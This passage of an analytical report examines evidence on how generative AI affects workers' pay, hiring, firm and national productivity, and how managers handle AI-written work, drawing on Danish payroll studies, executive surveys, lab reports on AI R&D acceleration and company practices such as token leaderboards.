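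The much lower figure of 3 to 7% also comes from the 2025 version and is based on workers' own reports of their pay and time savings. For someone earning $60,000 who saves 2.8% of their hours, that would be a raise of $50 to $120 a year. Humlum and Vestergaard advise caution about the exact figure because the payroll data are not precise enough to confirm it. Workers usually know if their pay has gone up but may not know whether AI was the reason.

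### Where the saved time went

Most users (85%) moved the time they saved with AI to other job tasks, about 30% spent more time on the tasks AI had sped up, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Most of the saved time therefore stayed at work, where the employer or its customers would normally benefit from it.

AI also created work. Where employers had done nothing to promote it, about 8% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, and where employers were active the figure was about 18%. Humlum and Vestergaard sorted people's descriptions of these tasks into types. About 42% involved producing things with AI, such as a marketing specialist prompting a chatbot for product descriptions. Another 35% involved checking AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace, for example by writing a policy on its use. (The shares add up to slightly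 more than 100%.)

So around three-fifths of the new tasks were work needed to use AI. Some of that work should be temporary, since a law firm needs to write its AI policy only once, but somebody has to check output for as long as the AI keeps producing it.

Some of the new work fell on people who had not chosen to use AI. Among workers who had never used a chatbot, 4% reported new work because of the technology. The share was 10% for teachers who had never used one, mostly because they had to watch for and respond to students' use of AI. No school would record this extra work as an effect of its own AI tools, because the students brought in the AI.

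Users who changed occupation after ChatGPT's release did see their earnings grow quickly, 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. Users were more likely than non-users to have made such a change, often moving into IT support or office work, where people can choose their own tools and don't need a licence. By December 2024, this difference was equal to about 4% of a full-time job per user.

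The researchers think AI may be helping people into better jobs, though only about 3 of the 12 points came from moving into occupations that generally pay better. They compared these switchers with all employed Danes, most of whom had stayed in the same occupation. People often change occupation because the new job pays more, with or without AI, so a comparison with people who switched without using AI would be more informative.

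The payroll result does not rule out a real effect of this kind. If an extra 4% of users switched and each gained 12%, average pay among users would rise by about 0.5%, well inside the study's margin of error.

All of these figures describe the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. The version that Humlum and Vestergaard published in March 2026 still uses the late-2024 survey and payroll records that end that December, and they do not appear to have published a later round. It does not measure how pay changes when an agent can do a day's work alone. The most recent Danish evidence on pay is the central bank's *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), which found no wage response through late 2025 at firms that first used AI in 2023, although employment did change.

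### An American study and a model that point to higher pay

In the United States, Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found that pay rose after ChatGPT's release in occupations more exposed to AI. They counted an occupation as exposed if people had asked the chatbot Claude for help with a larger share of its tasks than in the median occupation. They compared each exposed occupation with a combination of less exposed ones whose earnings had followed a similar path before ChatGPT. By August 2025, weekly earnings in the exposed occupations were $89 higher than this comparison predicted, in 2010 prices, and unemployment had barely changed.

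An extra $89 a week would be a very large effect, and there are reasons to doubt it. In the raw data, earnings rose by about $105 in the more exposed half of occupations and $60 in the less exposed half, a difference of $45. The rest of the estimate, about half, depends on which occupations and months the method uses for the comparison.

In April 2024, the survey behind the data also changed how it records high earners' pay. Before then, it recorded everyone earning above $2,884 a week at exactly that amount. Afterwards, it recorded top earners at the average for the highest-paid 3%. If one in 20 workers in an occupation was at the old limit and the new rule put them at $4,500, the occupation's average would rise by about $80 a week, or roughly $55 in 2010 prices, without anyone getting a raise. Exposed occupations pay better, so the change would affect them more. Chen and colleagues mention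 the new rule but describe no correction for it, and the sharpest rise in their data came in 2024 and 2025.

Some models predict that AI will eventually raise nearly everyone's pay. RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* summarises one by Fenella Carpena and Simon Galle, in which AI raises total real income by 8.7% and real wages rise in every occupation. High-school dropouts gain the most, about 9.3%, although they are unlikely to use AI much at work. In the model, AI makes many products cheaper, which benefits everyone, and workers move from jobs exposed to AI into other jobs. The share of people working as scientific technicians falls by about 2.5%, while the share in mechanics and transport rises by almost 1.5%.

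The Danish payroll result doesn't contradict this. If a chatbot user and a mechanic benefit equally from cheaper products, comparing users with non-users will show no difference. The model's weak point is its starting assumption, for which Carpena and Galle took the productivity gains that management consultants made with AI in experiments and scaled them to other occupations according to their exposure to AI. RFBerlin's summary calls this a strong assumption. In the GenAI Adoption Tracker, time savings in May 2026 equalled 2.2% of all American work hours. An 8.7% gain in income would take about four times as much, unless AI also made the work much better. More capable AI might achieve that. The model also assumes that workers can change occupation fairly easily. If they can't, people in the most exposed jobs would bear more of the adjustment, and some could lose pay even while total income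 rises.

### Why managers may not credit people who use AI

A worker who uses AI well might also miss a raise because the manager credits the AI. In six studies published in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026, Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and his colleagues tested how managers react to AI use.

*Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first study, in which 392 full-time managers played a game for real money. Each worker had produced a social media post and reported how many minutes it took. The managers never saw the posts and learned only whether detection software had classified each one as the worker's own writing, AI-generated or plagiarised. They then chose whether to rely on the reported time or pay to check it.

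Managers had a 68% chance of relying on the report when the worker had written the post alone, 24% when AI had written the post, and 11% when the post was plagiarised.

These figures are weaker evidence about trust in general than they seem, because a fairly small loss of trust could have produced most of the drop from 68% to 24%. A manager who relied on an honest report got $1.50, one who relied on an exaggerated report got nothing, and one who paid to check got $1. Relying on a report therefore earned more on average only if the report had more than a two-thirds chance of being honest. A manager who put that chance at 70% for one worker and 60% for another would rely on the first worker's report and check the second's.

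Managers also had a good reason to doubt this claim, because someone who produced a post in two minutes with ChatGPT has more room to exaggerate than someone who spent half an hour writing. However, managers rated AI users as less trustworthy on ordinary survey questions too. The penalty remained after the researchers accounted for how competent and professional managers thought the worker was, and even managers who used AI themselves imposed it.

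Blizovsky (2026), in the Israeli science magazine *Hayadan*, reports that the penalty persisted where the organisation merely allowed AI but was no longer statistically significant where it explicitly encouraged AI. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, writes that workers lose trust even where employers encourage AI. That claim goes further than the result supports, although a smaller penalty could have gone undetected in the experiment.

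In the Danish survey, only 43% of workers said their employer encouraged chatbots. Many of the others may have had reason to hide their use. A worker who hides the AI but shows the extra output could still earn a promotion, perhaps more easily than one who is open about it. If the worker also hides the extra output, they keep the free time, but the employer has nothing to reward. But suspicion of AI use can't be the main reason pay stayed flat, since it was just as flat where employers encouraged AI.

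Some workers say AI has helped their careers. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports a poll of 1,250 employed American adults in which 9% said they had received a promotion linked to AI between 2023 and 2026, and 6% said they had moved into a job that AI created. They may well be right, but some would have been promoted anyway. Even if AI caused every promotion and each came with a 10% raise, average pay would have risen by only 0.9%.

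### Fewer openings, especially for young workers

Pay records include only people who have a job. If firms respond to AI by hiring fewer people, applicants lose out, but a study of users' pay doesn't include them.

The best-known evidence for this is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which uses data from the American payroll company ADP. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 6% between late 2022 and mid-2025, while older workers in the same occupations gained jobs. The losses occurred where AI automates tasks rather than assists people, and wages hardly changed. This pattern fits the idea that AI can do the routine work firms used to give beginners.

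But the ADP study compared occupations by their exposure to AI, not firms by whether they used it. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in early-career jobs in Denmark, where the share of these workers in exposed occupations dropped by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. They could also compare workplaces, and those that encouraged chatbot use cut these jobs no more than others did. Even the largest effect consistent with their estimates would explain only 0.14 points of the drop, less than a quarter. The researchers suggest that the wider economy may have caused the drop, or that firms stopped hiring because they *expected* AI to do the work.

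In the central bank's newer study, by contrast, Bonin and colleagues found that in the third year after first using AI, firms had about 11% fewer workers than their earlier growth would have predicted, relative to similar firms without AI. The gap came entirely from firms with fewer than 100 full-time workers, which were about 15% below trend, while larger firms stayed on trend. Firms hired fewer people rather than laying workers off. Employment in occupations exposed to AI was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations, and the fall was sharper among young university graduates.

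The later end date explains only part of the disagreement. The central bank's gap had already reached about 6% after two years, around when Humlum and Vestergaard's records end, yet their estimates rule out a difference of more than 2% in total hours. The two studies also define adoption differently. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not, but many people in the second group used chatbots anyway, which would make any effect harder to see. The central bank compared early adopters with firms that reported no AI use, which is probably a cleaner comparison.

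One weakness of the study by Bonin and colleagues is that it predicts each firm's growth from only two years, 2021 and 2022. A firm that grew by 10% a year in that period and then slowed to 6% for ordinary reasons would be about 10% below its predicted size after three years. This would distort the result only if firms that adopted AI were more likely to slow down than others, for instance because they had been growing unusually fast. Even then, a general slowdown would not easily explain why the gap is so much larger in exposed occupations. Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the difference, since a firm may adopt AI and limit hiring as parts of the same plan.

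The people these firms did not hire seem to have found other work. Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) reports that the bank found no clear effect on total employment. Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, took this as a sign that workers had gone to other firms.

American studies that compare occupations or industries by exposure to AI have produced conflicting results on jobs. Chen and colleagues cite one by Dominski and Lee that links rising exposure to lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours. Another, by Johnston and Makridis, found that jobs and pay grew more in exposed sectors, especially for young and highly educated workers.

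### Exposure, use and changed tasks

Much of this disagreement comes from treating exposure to AI as if it were use. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, compared exposure scores with a national survey of what American workers do. The scores explained only part of the difference in AI use between occupations, and in most occupations fewer than half of workers used AI.

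The difference between working in an exposed occupation and using AI can change how plausible a result looks. Suppose AI use is 30 percentage points more common in exposed occupations than in others. If AI raises average earnings in exposed occupations by $89 a week and only users benefit, each additional user must be earning almost $300 a week more. That is hard to believe when Danish users reported saving less than 3% of their time. Either non-users gained too, or something other than AI raised pay in those occupations.

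Exposure to AI can also be a misleading measure of its effect on jobs. In Denmark, industries more exposed to AI lost employment relative to others, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of this pattern to firms that adopted AI. The rest arose because the exposed industries had more firms that were shrinking whether they used AI or not. Without data on adoption, researchers could easily have attributed the entire pattern to AI.

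A second lesson for labour economists is to look at tasks before pay. In the Danish data, people's duties changed within two years, but average earnings and recorded hours did not. Humlum and Vestergaard suspect the two are connected because a firm that can absorb AI by rearranging duties has less need to change pay or hours. In their summary for policymakers, they recommend that statistical agencies track tasks alongside pay and employment. Both kinds of data are needed because payroll records alone would have missed the change in duties, while surveys alone would have suggested benefits that did not appear in average pay.

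However, changed tasks are not necessarily a gain. A marketing specialist who now runs twice as many campaigns and a teacher who now checks essays for AI writing would both report new work. To distinguish these cases, a survey would also have to ask who wanted the new work and what people stopped doing to make time for it.

In such studies, researchers will also have trouble finding people to compare with AI users. The share of Danish firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, and Bonin and colleagues argue that the remaining non-users are already too unusual for a fair comparison. Far fewer firms had adopted AI agents by early 2026, so researchers could still collect data on pay, hiring and tasks before most firms start using agents.

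## Whether the gains appear in company and national output

Although pay in Denmark stayed flat, employers or their customers may have gained from AI. If the time AI saves isn't lost to checking, waiting for approval and writing unnecessary memos, firms should sell more per employee and countries should produce more per hour of work. Most executives say they have seen no such effect at their own firms, and economists disagree about whether American productivity data show one.

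### How large an effect to look for

Suppose half of a country's workers use AI and each saves 3% of their working time, roughly what Danish users reported. The total saving is

0.5 × 3% = 1.5% of all hours worked

If every saved minute went into work of average value, output per hour would rise by about 1.5%. If colleagues lost a third of the saved time to extra reading and repairs, and another third went into tasks nobody needed, the rise would be 0.5%. These estimates leave out improvements in quality and treat everyone's time as equally valuable, so the effect on output could be somewhat larger. Agents that do whole days of work might save far more than 3%. But for the chatbots behind most of the evidence, the likely rise is a percent or two, spread over several years.

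No single firm could detect a 1.5% effect in its sales. Suppose growth in sales per employee varies between firms with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, because of such things as lost contracts and new products. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the team trial, detecting the effect would take about 16 × (10 ÷ 1.5)² ≈ 710 firms with AI and the same number without it.

Sales per employee can also be a misleading measure of productivity. It rises if staff start working unpaid evenings, even though nobody produces more per hour, and it stays flat if competition passes the whole gain on to clients in lower prices. It also leaves out the cost of the AI. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents. A firm with a few such people could sell more per employee and still make less money.

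National statistics account for price changes better, because statisticians adjust output for inflation, but they miss other gains. Much of what governments produce has no market price, so statisticians often value it by what it costs to produce. If a civil servant handles twice as many applications for the same salary, measured output may not rise.

### What executives report

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) report the best survey of firms so far in *Firm Data on AI*. With three central banks and an Australian university, they asked executives at nearly 6,000 firms the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Most respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. Respondents weren't paid, which reduces the risk of impostors taking part for money.

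| | Firms using AI | No effect on employment in past 3 years | No effect on productivity in past 3 years | Expected effect on productivity in next 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 89% | 91% | +2.3% |
| United Kingdom | 71% | 89% | 89% | +1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | 95% | 91% | +0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | 81% | 79% | +0.9% |
| All four | 69% | over 90% | 89% | +1.4% |

The 89% includes firms that don't use AI. Even if every firm that noticed an effect on productivity used AI, those firms would make up about 16% of AI users, so at least five in six firms using AI had noticed no effect.

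A firm that counts as using AI may use it very little, though. The survey counted a firm as a user if it used any of several technologies, including robots and image software, and only 41% of firms generated text with language models. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. An American government survey with different questions put the share of businesses using AI at 18% in December 2025.

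The answers also can't rule out small gains. Executives could choose no effect, an effect of up to 5% in either direction, or a larger one. An executive whose firm had gained half a percent might not have noticed, and would almost certainly have chosen "no effect". Yotzov and colleagues counted each small effect as 2.5% and each large one as 7.5%, which gave an average productivity gain of 0.29% over three years. That is well below the 1.5% in the example above, but it is an average of impressions, so I wouldn't rely much on the second decimal place.

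The same executives expect much more from the next three years. On average, they predict that AI will raise productivity by 1.4%, cut employment by 0.7% and raise output by 0.8%. About half of the expected productivity gain would therefore come from employing fewer people. British firms expect to make about two-thirds of the cut by hiring fewer people. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

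Sixty percent of firms expect AI to have no effect on productivity, 25% expect a small effect and 12% expect a large one. With the values the researchers assigned, including 7.5% for a large effect, that 12% of firms contributes about three-fifths of the expected gains. If those firms have 20% in mind instead, the average prediction roughly doubles, to 2.9%.

Yotzov and colleagues show that these executives are good at forecasting their own sales and employment a year ahead. Forecasting how much of a change will be due to AI is harder, and nobody can check that forecast against the accounts afterwards.

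*The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by a group at the MIT Media Lab, gave a much gloomier figure, claiming that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The group interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected answers from 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects, which is thin evidence for a claim about organisations in general. The successful 5% had put a custom-built AI tool into regular use, but only 20% had got as far as a pilot. About a quarter of the organisations that tried such a tool therefore went on to use it, which is fairly ordinary for new business software. A firm can also save time without having measured any effect on profit.

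### The productivity J-curve

Flat productivity could also mean that firms are still investing in changes that will help them later. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) describe a *productivity J-curve*, in which measured productivity falls or stays flat while firms invest in reorganising around a new general technology, then rises. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, gives the classic example of electricity. Factories had arranged their machines around a large central engine and its belts. Electric power allowed a different layout, but owners had to be willing to redesign the factory.

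The dip is partly an accounting effect. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million a year. In the first year with AI, it uses six people's time to clean up data, train staff and redesign procedures. Sales fall to $9.4 million, so measured productivity is down 6%. If the new procedures are worth $600,000, the firm has produced as much as before, but its sales figures leave out what it built for itself. Later, all 100 people return to ordinary work and the new procedures raise sales to $11 million. Measured productivity is then up 17% from the bottom of the dip, which overstates the 10% gain from the new procedures.

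The best evidence that firms can lose from AI before they gain is *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran and colleagues, 2025), which uses US Census Bureau data on manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. Adopting AI in production lowered productivity and profits in the short run. Older businesses lost the most, and about a third of their loss came from abandoning structured management practices. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others.

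That last result applies only to firms that survived, so the later part of the curve may look better than it was. The study also covers industrial AI from before ChatGPT, which often came with new robots. An office can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, so its dip may be shallower. But it may also never reorganise its work, in which case it has made no investment that could pay off later.

A firm that is temporarily using the time AI saves for training and redesign can have the same sales per employee as a firm that is losing that time to rework. Suppose two firms each save 1,000 hours a month with AI. The first spends 800 of them on training and redesign and 200 on correcting AI's mistakes, while the second spends 200 on training and 800 on corrections. A year later, the training and redesign are finished and both firms use AI twice as much, so each saves 2,000 hours a month. Corrections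 have also doubled, to 400 hours at the first firm and 1,600 at the second, which leaves net gains of 1,600 and 400 hours a month.

If the extra time people spend when they adopt AI is an investment, it should fall as they gain experience. When a team that has used AI for two years spends as long on corrections per finished project as a team that started two months ago, the time was probably not an investment. A buildup of unfinished work is a less reliable sign, because McElheran and colleagues found that it also grew at manufacturers that had recently adopted AI. Without a date by which the gain should appear, people can use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing result.

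### Google DeepMind's two accounts of its own progress

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concluded that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company, even though an AI laboratory ought to be one of the first places where gains reach final output. Its staff know the tools well, and much of their work is programming.

According to the news site Decrypt, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but the lab's internal index of model capability kept rising at a steady rate. The Argon model scored above the trend, which Google credited to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

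The 88% is weaker evidence about saved time than it seems. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site, explains that Google counted a change as fully autonomous if it took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. A programmer who gave four short instructions and saved a whole day would be among the 88%. Huxiu also puts AI's share of code changes at 91.3% in September and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI report similar shares.

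Six weeks after the safety report, DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict it. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

Kavukcuoglu could be right that AI mattered a great deal, and the safety report could also be right that the pace hadn't changed. New models usually get harder to improve, so AI's help may have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. The capability index can't show whether this happened, because nobody knows how it would have moved without AI.

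A moderate speed-up could also be hard to see. If programming takes a quarter of the time between one model and the next, making it three times as fast shortens that time by only about 17% (Amdahl's law). Training runs still take months, and faster programming does not produce more chips. An index based on a handful of models might not show such a small change.

Google released three more Gemini 4 models between the report and the interview, so Kavukcuoglu may have been describing something newer. He also had reasons to sound confident. Cailian Press (2026), a Chinese financial news agency, reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had lost nearly $500 billion in market value in one day the month before, after its plan to spend up to $205 billion on AI this year alarmed investors. In a safety report, the temptation is to understate acceleration, because rapid acceleration would be a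 warning sign. But the report rests on a measured trend, so it is the better evidence about the period up to October.

Other laboratories may be gaining more. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But if both laboratories' findings are roughly right, the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much faster an organisation produces its intended output.

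### The argument over American productivity

Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote both the customer-support study and the J-curve paper, thinks the gains have reached the national figures. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports Brynjolfsson's view that American productivity growth roughly doubled in 2025, to about 2.7%, and that the economy is entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve. Output kept growing while firms added very few workers, as we would expect if AI let existing staff do more.

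We would also expect output per hour to rise if there were few new workers to hire. In the speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) puts job creation in 2025 near zero but adds that the labour force hardly grew either. If output grows by 2.5% and hours don't grow, output per hour rises by 2.5% whatever the cause. A firm that stops recruiting beginners also raises its average output per worker for a while, because the people who remain are more experienced.

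The time savings that workers report are too small to explain the jump in productivity growth. Growth of 2.7% is about 1.3 percentage points above the previous decade's average. Even if all the time saved in the GenAI Adoption Tracker (2.2% of work hours by May 2026) had become output, it would have added only about 0.6 points a year since ChatGPT appeared. The American executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported a gain of less than 0.3% over three years, or about 0.1 points a year. AI may have raised productivity in other ways, and the time savings may have grown especially fast in 2025, but it is hard to explain the whole 1.3 points with these figures.

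One good year of productivity growth is weak evidence of gains from AI. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from the technology policy institute ITIF, puts average American productivity growth at 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and 1.6% since. Economists still don't fully agree on why growth slowed, even with nearly two decades of data.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, is more sceptical than Brynjolfsson. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), he calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Furman separates the effect of using AI from the effect of building it. He estimates that data-centre construction has so far raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. The 0.3% is small relative to the investment because most of the money is spent on imports. This construction would raise GDP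 even if AI saved office workers no time.

Furman's reading seems safer for now because he wrote nine months after Brynjolfsson and had more data. It is consistent with real gains of the size that workers report, since other influences on productivity could easily mask a gain of half a point a year.

The disagreement matters for interest rates. Kevin Warsh, then President Trump's nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, argued early in 2026 that an AI productivity boom would allow rate cuts, because an economy that can produce more can grow faster without inflation. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Macro Outlook* notes that leading academics dismissed this argument in a Financial Times poll. In the short run, AI may push prices up. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, counts roughly $300 billion of investment commitments by the major AI firms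 in 2025 and finds that demand from AI has already raised consumer electronics prices.

Forecasts for the next decade differ far more than estimates of past gains. Yotzov and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise American productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years, and Briggs and Kodnani's estimate of 1.5 percentage points a year, which compounds to about 16% over the decade. The two aren't strictly comparable, because Acemoglu's measure also counts capital such as machinery as an input. The executives' 1.4% over three years would come to almost 5% over ten at the same pace.

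Industry data could help decide between these views sooner than national totals. If AI is behind the recent growth, productivity should rise first where people use AI most. If it grew just as fast in construction and restaurants, AI would be an unlikely explanation. In Britain, executives in information and communications reported a gain of 0.8% so far, and those in professional and scientific firms reported 0.5%, both above the average.

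## What managers can do about it

A manager can change who bears the burden of AI-written work inside one company, but can't do much about national productivity. Hardly anyone has run a proper trial of the practices companies have adopted so far. Most of the evidence is either about what went wrong at companies that did the opposite or from open-source projects, where many contributors are volunteers.

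### Making the sender answer for the work

A rule that makes senders responsible for AI output gives them a reason to check it. In the earlier example of the AI-drafted report, 20 minutes of checking saved six readers a total of one hour.

Shopify's Lütke believes that only people can take responsibility, because nobody can punish a machine for its mistakes. He told Farnam Street that River, the company's AI agent, works only in chat channels that all staff can read. He wanted people to learn by watching each other use it. The open channels also let colleagues see whether someone thought about a request or just approved whatever came back.

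The computer company Oxide has written the same principle into rules. Staff may not use AI to write chat messages, emails or review comments, though they may use it to edit an email. Engineers must review AI-generated code themselves before asking anyone else to. Once a colleague has started reviewing, the engineer shouldn't respond to comments by regenerating all the code, because the colleague would have to start again. AI may draft technical documentation and detailed replies to customers' tenders, as long as the author verifies them.

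Oxide reasons that writing used to take more effort than reading, so a reader who struggled with a difficult passage could assume that the writer understood it. That assumption fails if the writer never read the text. Oxide doesn't think disclosing AI use is enough, since people can use disclosure to distance themselves from the result. Honest people may also lose some of others' trust when they disclose, as happened in Meyers's experiments with managers.

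Oxide gives no figures on whether its rules save anyone time, and the rules may not suit other companies. Oxide hires for writing ability, so it can expect everyone to write their own emails. At a company where many people work in a second language, the same ban could make emails harder to read. The ban would also be hard to enforce. Oxide runs its public writing through an AI detector called Pangram, but checking everyday messages this way would probably make colleagues suspicious of each other.

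A responsibility rule also does nothing about volume. Someone can carefully check five memos that nobody needed.

### Rewarding accepted results instead of AI use

In 2025 and 2026, several large companies ranked or judged staff by how much AI they used. They usually counted *tokens*, the short pieces of text by which AI suppliers measure and bill usage.

An employee at Meta built a leaderboard of AI token use that covered more than 85,000 people. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter about software engineering, that they used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. He puts the cost at $900 million at list prices, or perhaps $100 million or more after discounts, and even $100 million would be almost $1,200 per person. Engineers told him that people near the top were producing throwaway work, and that careless AI-generated code seemed to have caused some outages. Meta took the leaderboard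 down after the press reported on it. One engineer suspected that the company had wanted the extra usage as training data for its own coding model.

A Microsoft engineer told Gergely about inflating token use to avoid seeming to use too little AI. The engineer asked AI questions that the documentation already answered, and had it build prototypes only to throw them away.

Salesforce showed its engineers a minimum expected spend, at one point $100 on one coding tool and $70 on another. Many looked up what their colleagues were spending and aimed slightly above the average. If everyone does this, the average keeps rising. *Salesforce sets monthly AI spending limits by job role* (Kervin, 2026) reports that the company had moved towards limits by December 2026. Staff now have monthly budgets of $100 to $1,000 and need a business case to spend more. A limit doesn't measure value either, but it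 does require the heaviest users to explain what the money is for.

Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon staff ran the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard. heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* adds that the company aimed for 80% of its developers to use AI every week. After the leaderboard ran up costs, a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, asked employees not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* reports that, according to Amazon, staff had created the ranking unofficially and the company didn't judge performance by AI use. If so, people will waste money on a ranking even when no pay or promotion depends on it. Amazon now measures how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code, which still seems to give no credit to someone who solves a problem without AI.

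Much of this comes from unnamed employees, and nobody has measured how much of the usage was waste. But several companies changed course, which suggests their managers also saw a problem. *‘I’m not going to force you’* (Munis, 2026) reports that Duolingo dropped AI use from its performance reviews about a year after announcing the policy. Staff had asked whether they were supposed to use AI for its own sake, according to Entrepreneur's *Duolingo’s CEO Sparked Backlash Over Performance Reviews*. Von Ahn, Duolingo's CEO, now wants reviews to judge how well people do their jobs.

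Shopify kept its usage figures but renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. The company can also cut off a person's access when their spending jumps within a day, a safeguard that has caught runaway AI agents. The head of engineering talks to the biggest spenders about what they are building. These conversations take a manager's time, but unlike token counts, they can distinguish valuable projects from pointless ones.

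Farris (2026), ActivTrak's chief executive, also argues against rewarding AI consumption. In *ActivTrak CEO*, she reports that "healthy utilization", the company's measure of a sustainable workload, peaked at 75% among people who used AI for routine tasks and was about five percentage points lower among those who had built it into their daily workflows. This is weak evidence against heavy use, because only 2% of the people studied were in the second group and the measure doesn't show what anyone achieved. Her more convincing example is from her own company, where staff were using the newest and most powerful AI model to reword customer emails.

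Managers can instead reward accepted work, such as a report a client approved or a code change that went into the product, though people can game acceptance too. At the software company with a target for merged pull requests, reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Acceptance means more if the person who accepts the work has to use it and has no target to meet. It also helps to check a few months later whether people still use the work or had to redo it.

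Important work is also hard to count. An analyst who spends three months finding out why customers leave may produce one accepted result, and a manager still has to judge what that result is worth.

### Protecting reviewers' time

If reviewers are the bottleneck, faster drafting mostly makes the queue longer. A company can limit the amount of work in progress, meaning work that people have started but not finished. A formula called Little's law shows how this affects waiting:

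average time from start to finish = items in progress / items finished per day

If a team has 40 reports in progress and finishes eight a day, each report takes five days on average. If the team limits itself to 16 in progress, each takes two. The team still finishes eight a day, but authors who reach the limit can't start new reports and can spend the time checking their own drafts or helping with reviews. The limit does little good if they keep writing and store the extra drafts on their own computers, because those drafts still have to wait. People might also respond to the limit by putting more into each report.

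Some evidence suggests that large pieces of work get stuck. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, analysed 643,272 pull requests in open-source projects. They estimated that a pull request with twice as many added lines was about 7% less likely to get merged at any given moment. The difference is small, and splitting a change in two gives reviewers two things to review. Small changes may be easier to check well, as DORA's survey suggests, but the pull-request figures don't show that small changes save reviewers time overall.

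A company can also reserve hours for reviewing and lower the reviewers' other targets to match. If five reviewers each set aside two hours a day, they have 50 hours a week, enough for 100 half-hour reviews. If 130 items arrive, the manager can see that the team needs more reviewers or fewer submissions. Without reserved hours, the reviewers would probably do the extra 15 hours of work in the evening or skip some of the checks. In the queueing model, waits get very long when reviewers have almost no slack, which is a reason to reserve more hours than the average week requires.

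Reviewers also need credit for reviewing. If promotion depends only on a person's own output, each hour spent on a colleague's report slightly hurts their chances. Crediting the number of reviews would reward people for approving everything quickly. Crediting the hours reserved for review, and having someone recheck a few approved items each month, should work better, though this too is a guess that hasn't been shown in a trial.

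### Letting AI do some of the reviewing

Xu and colleagues mainly studied Copilot Reviewer, an AI reviewer that GitHub released in February 2025. It comments on each pull request and suggests corrections, but a person still decides whether to merge it. The researchers collected about 975,000 pull requests from March 2024 to February 2026, across 3,937 projects written mainly in Python. Of the people who reviewed them, 689 began using Copilot Reviewer and 1,902 never did.

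People started in different months, so the researchers could make a difference-in-differences comparison with those who had not started yet. Their estimates are averages over the months after someone began using the tool:

| | Change with Copilot Reviewer |
|---|---|
| Pull requests each maintainer reviewed | +10% |
| Review comments per pull request | +14% |
| Pull requests from people | +8% |
| Pull requests from bots | +5% |
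| Lines added per pull request from a person | −14% |
| Lines added per pull request from a bot | +4% |

Pull requests from people jumped in the first month, soon returned to their earlier level and eventually fell below the comparison group's. Pull requests from bots kept rising. Xu and colleagues conclude that the AI reviewer makes reviewing more efficient but adds to the maintenance burden by encouraging more submissions.

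Some evidence supports the first part of this. At any given moment, pull requests from people were about 4% more likely to be merged if Copilot had reviewed them, though the advantage was smaller for longer changes.

The evidence for a heavier burden is less clear. Someone who used to review 20 pull requests a month would now review about 22, but the study didn't measure hours, and the AI may have helped that person review more in the same time. The increase in comments is unsurprising if the count includes Copilot's own. Pull requests from people rose 8% in number but were 14% shorter, which would leave maintainers with about 7% less code from people to read.

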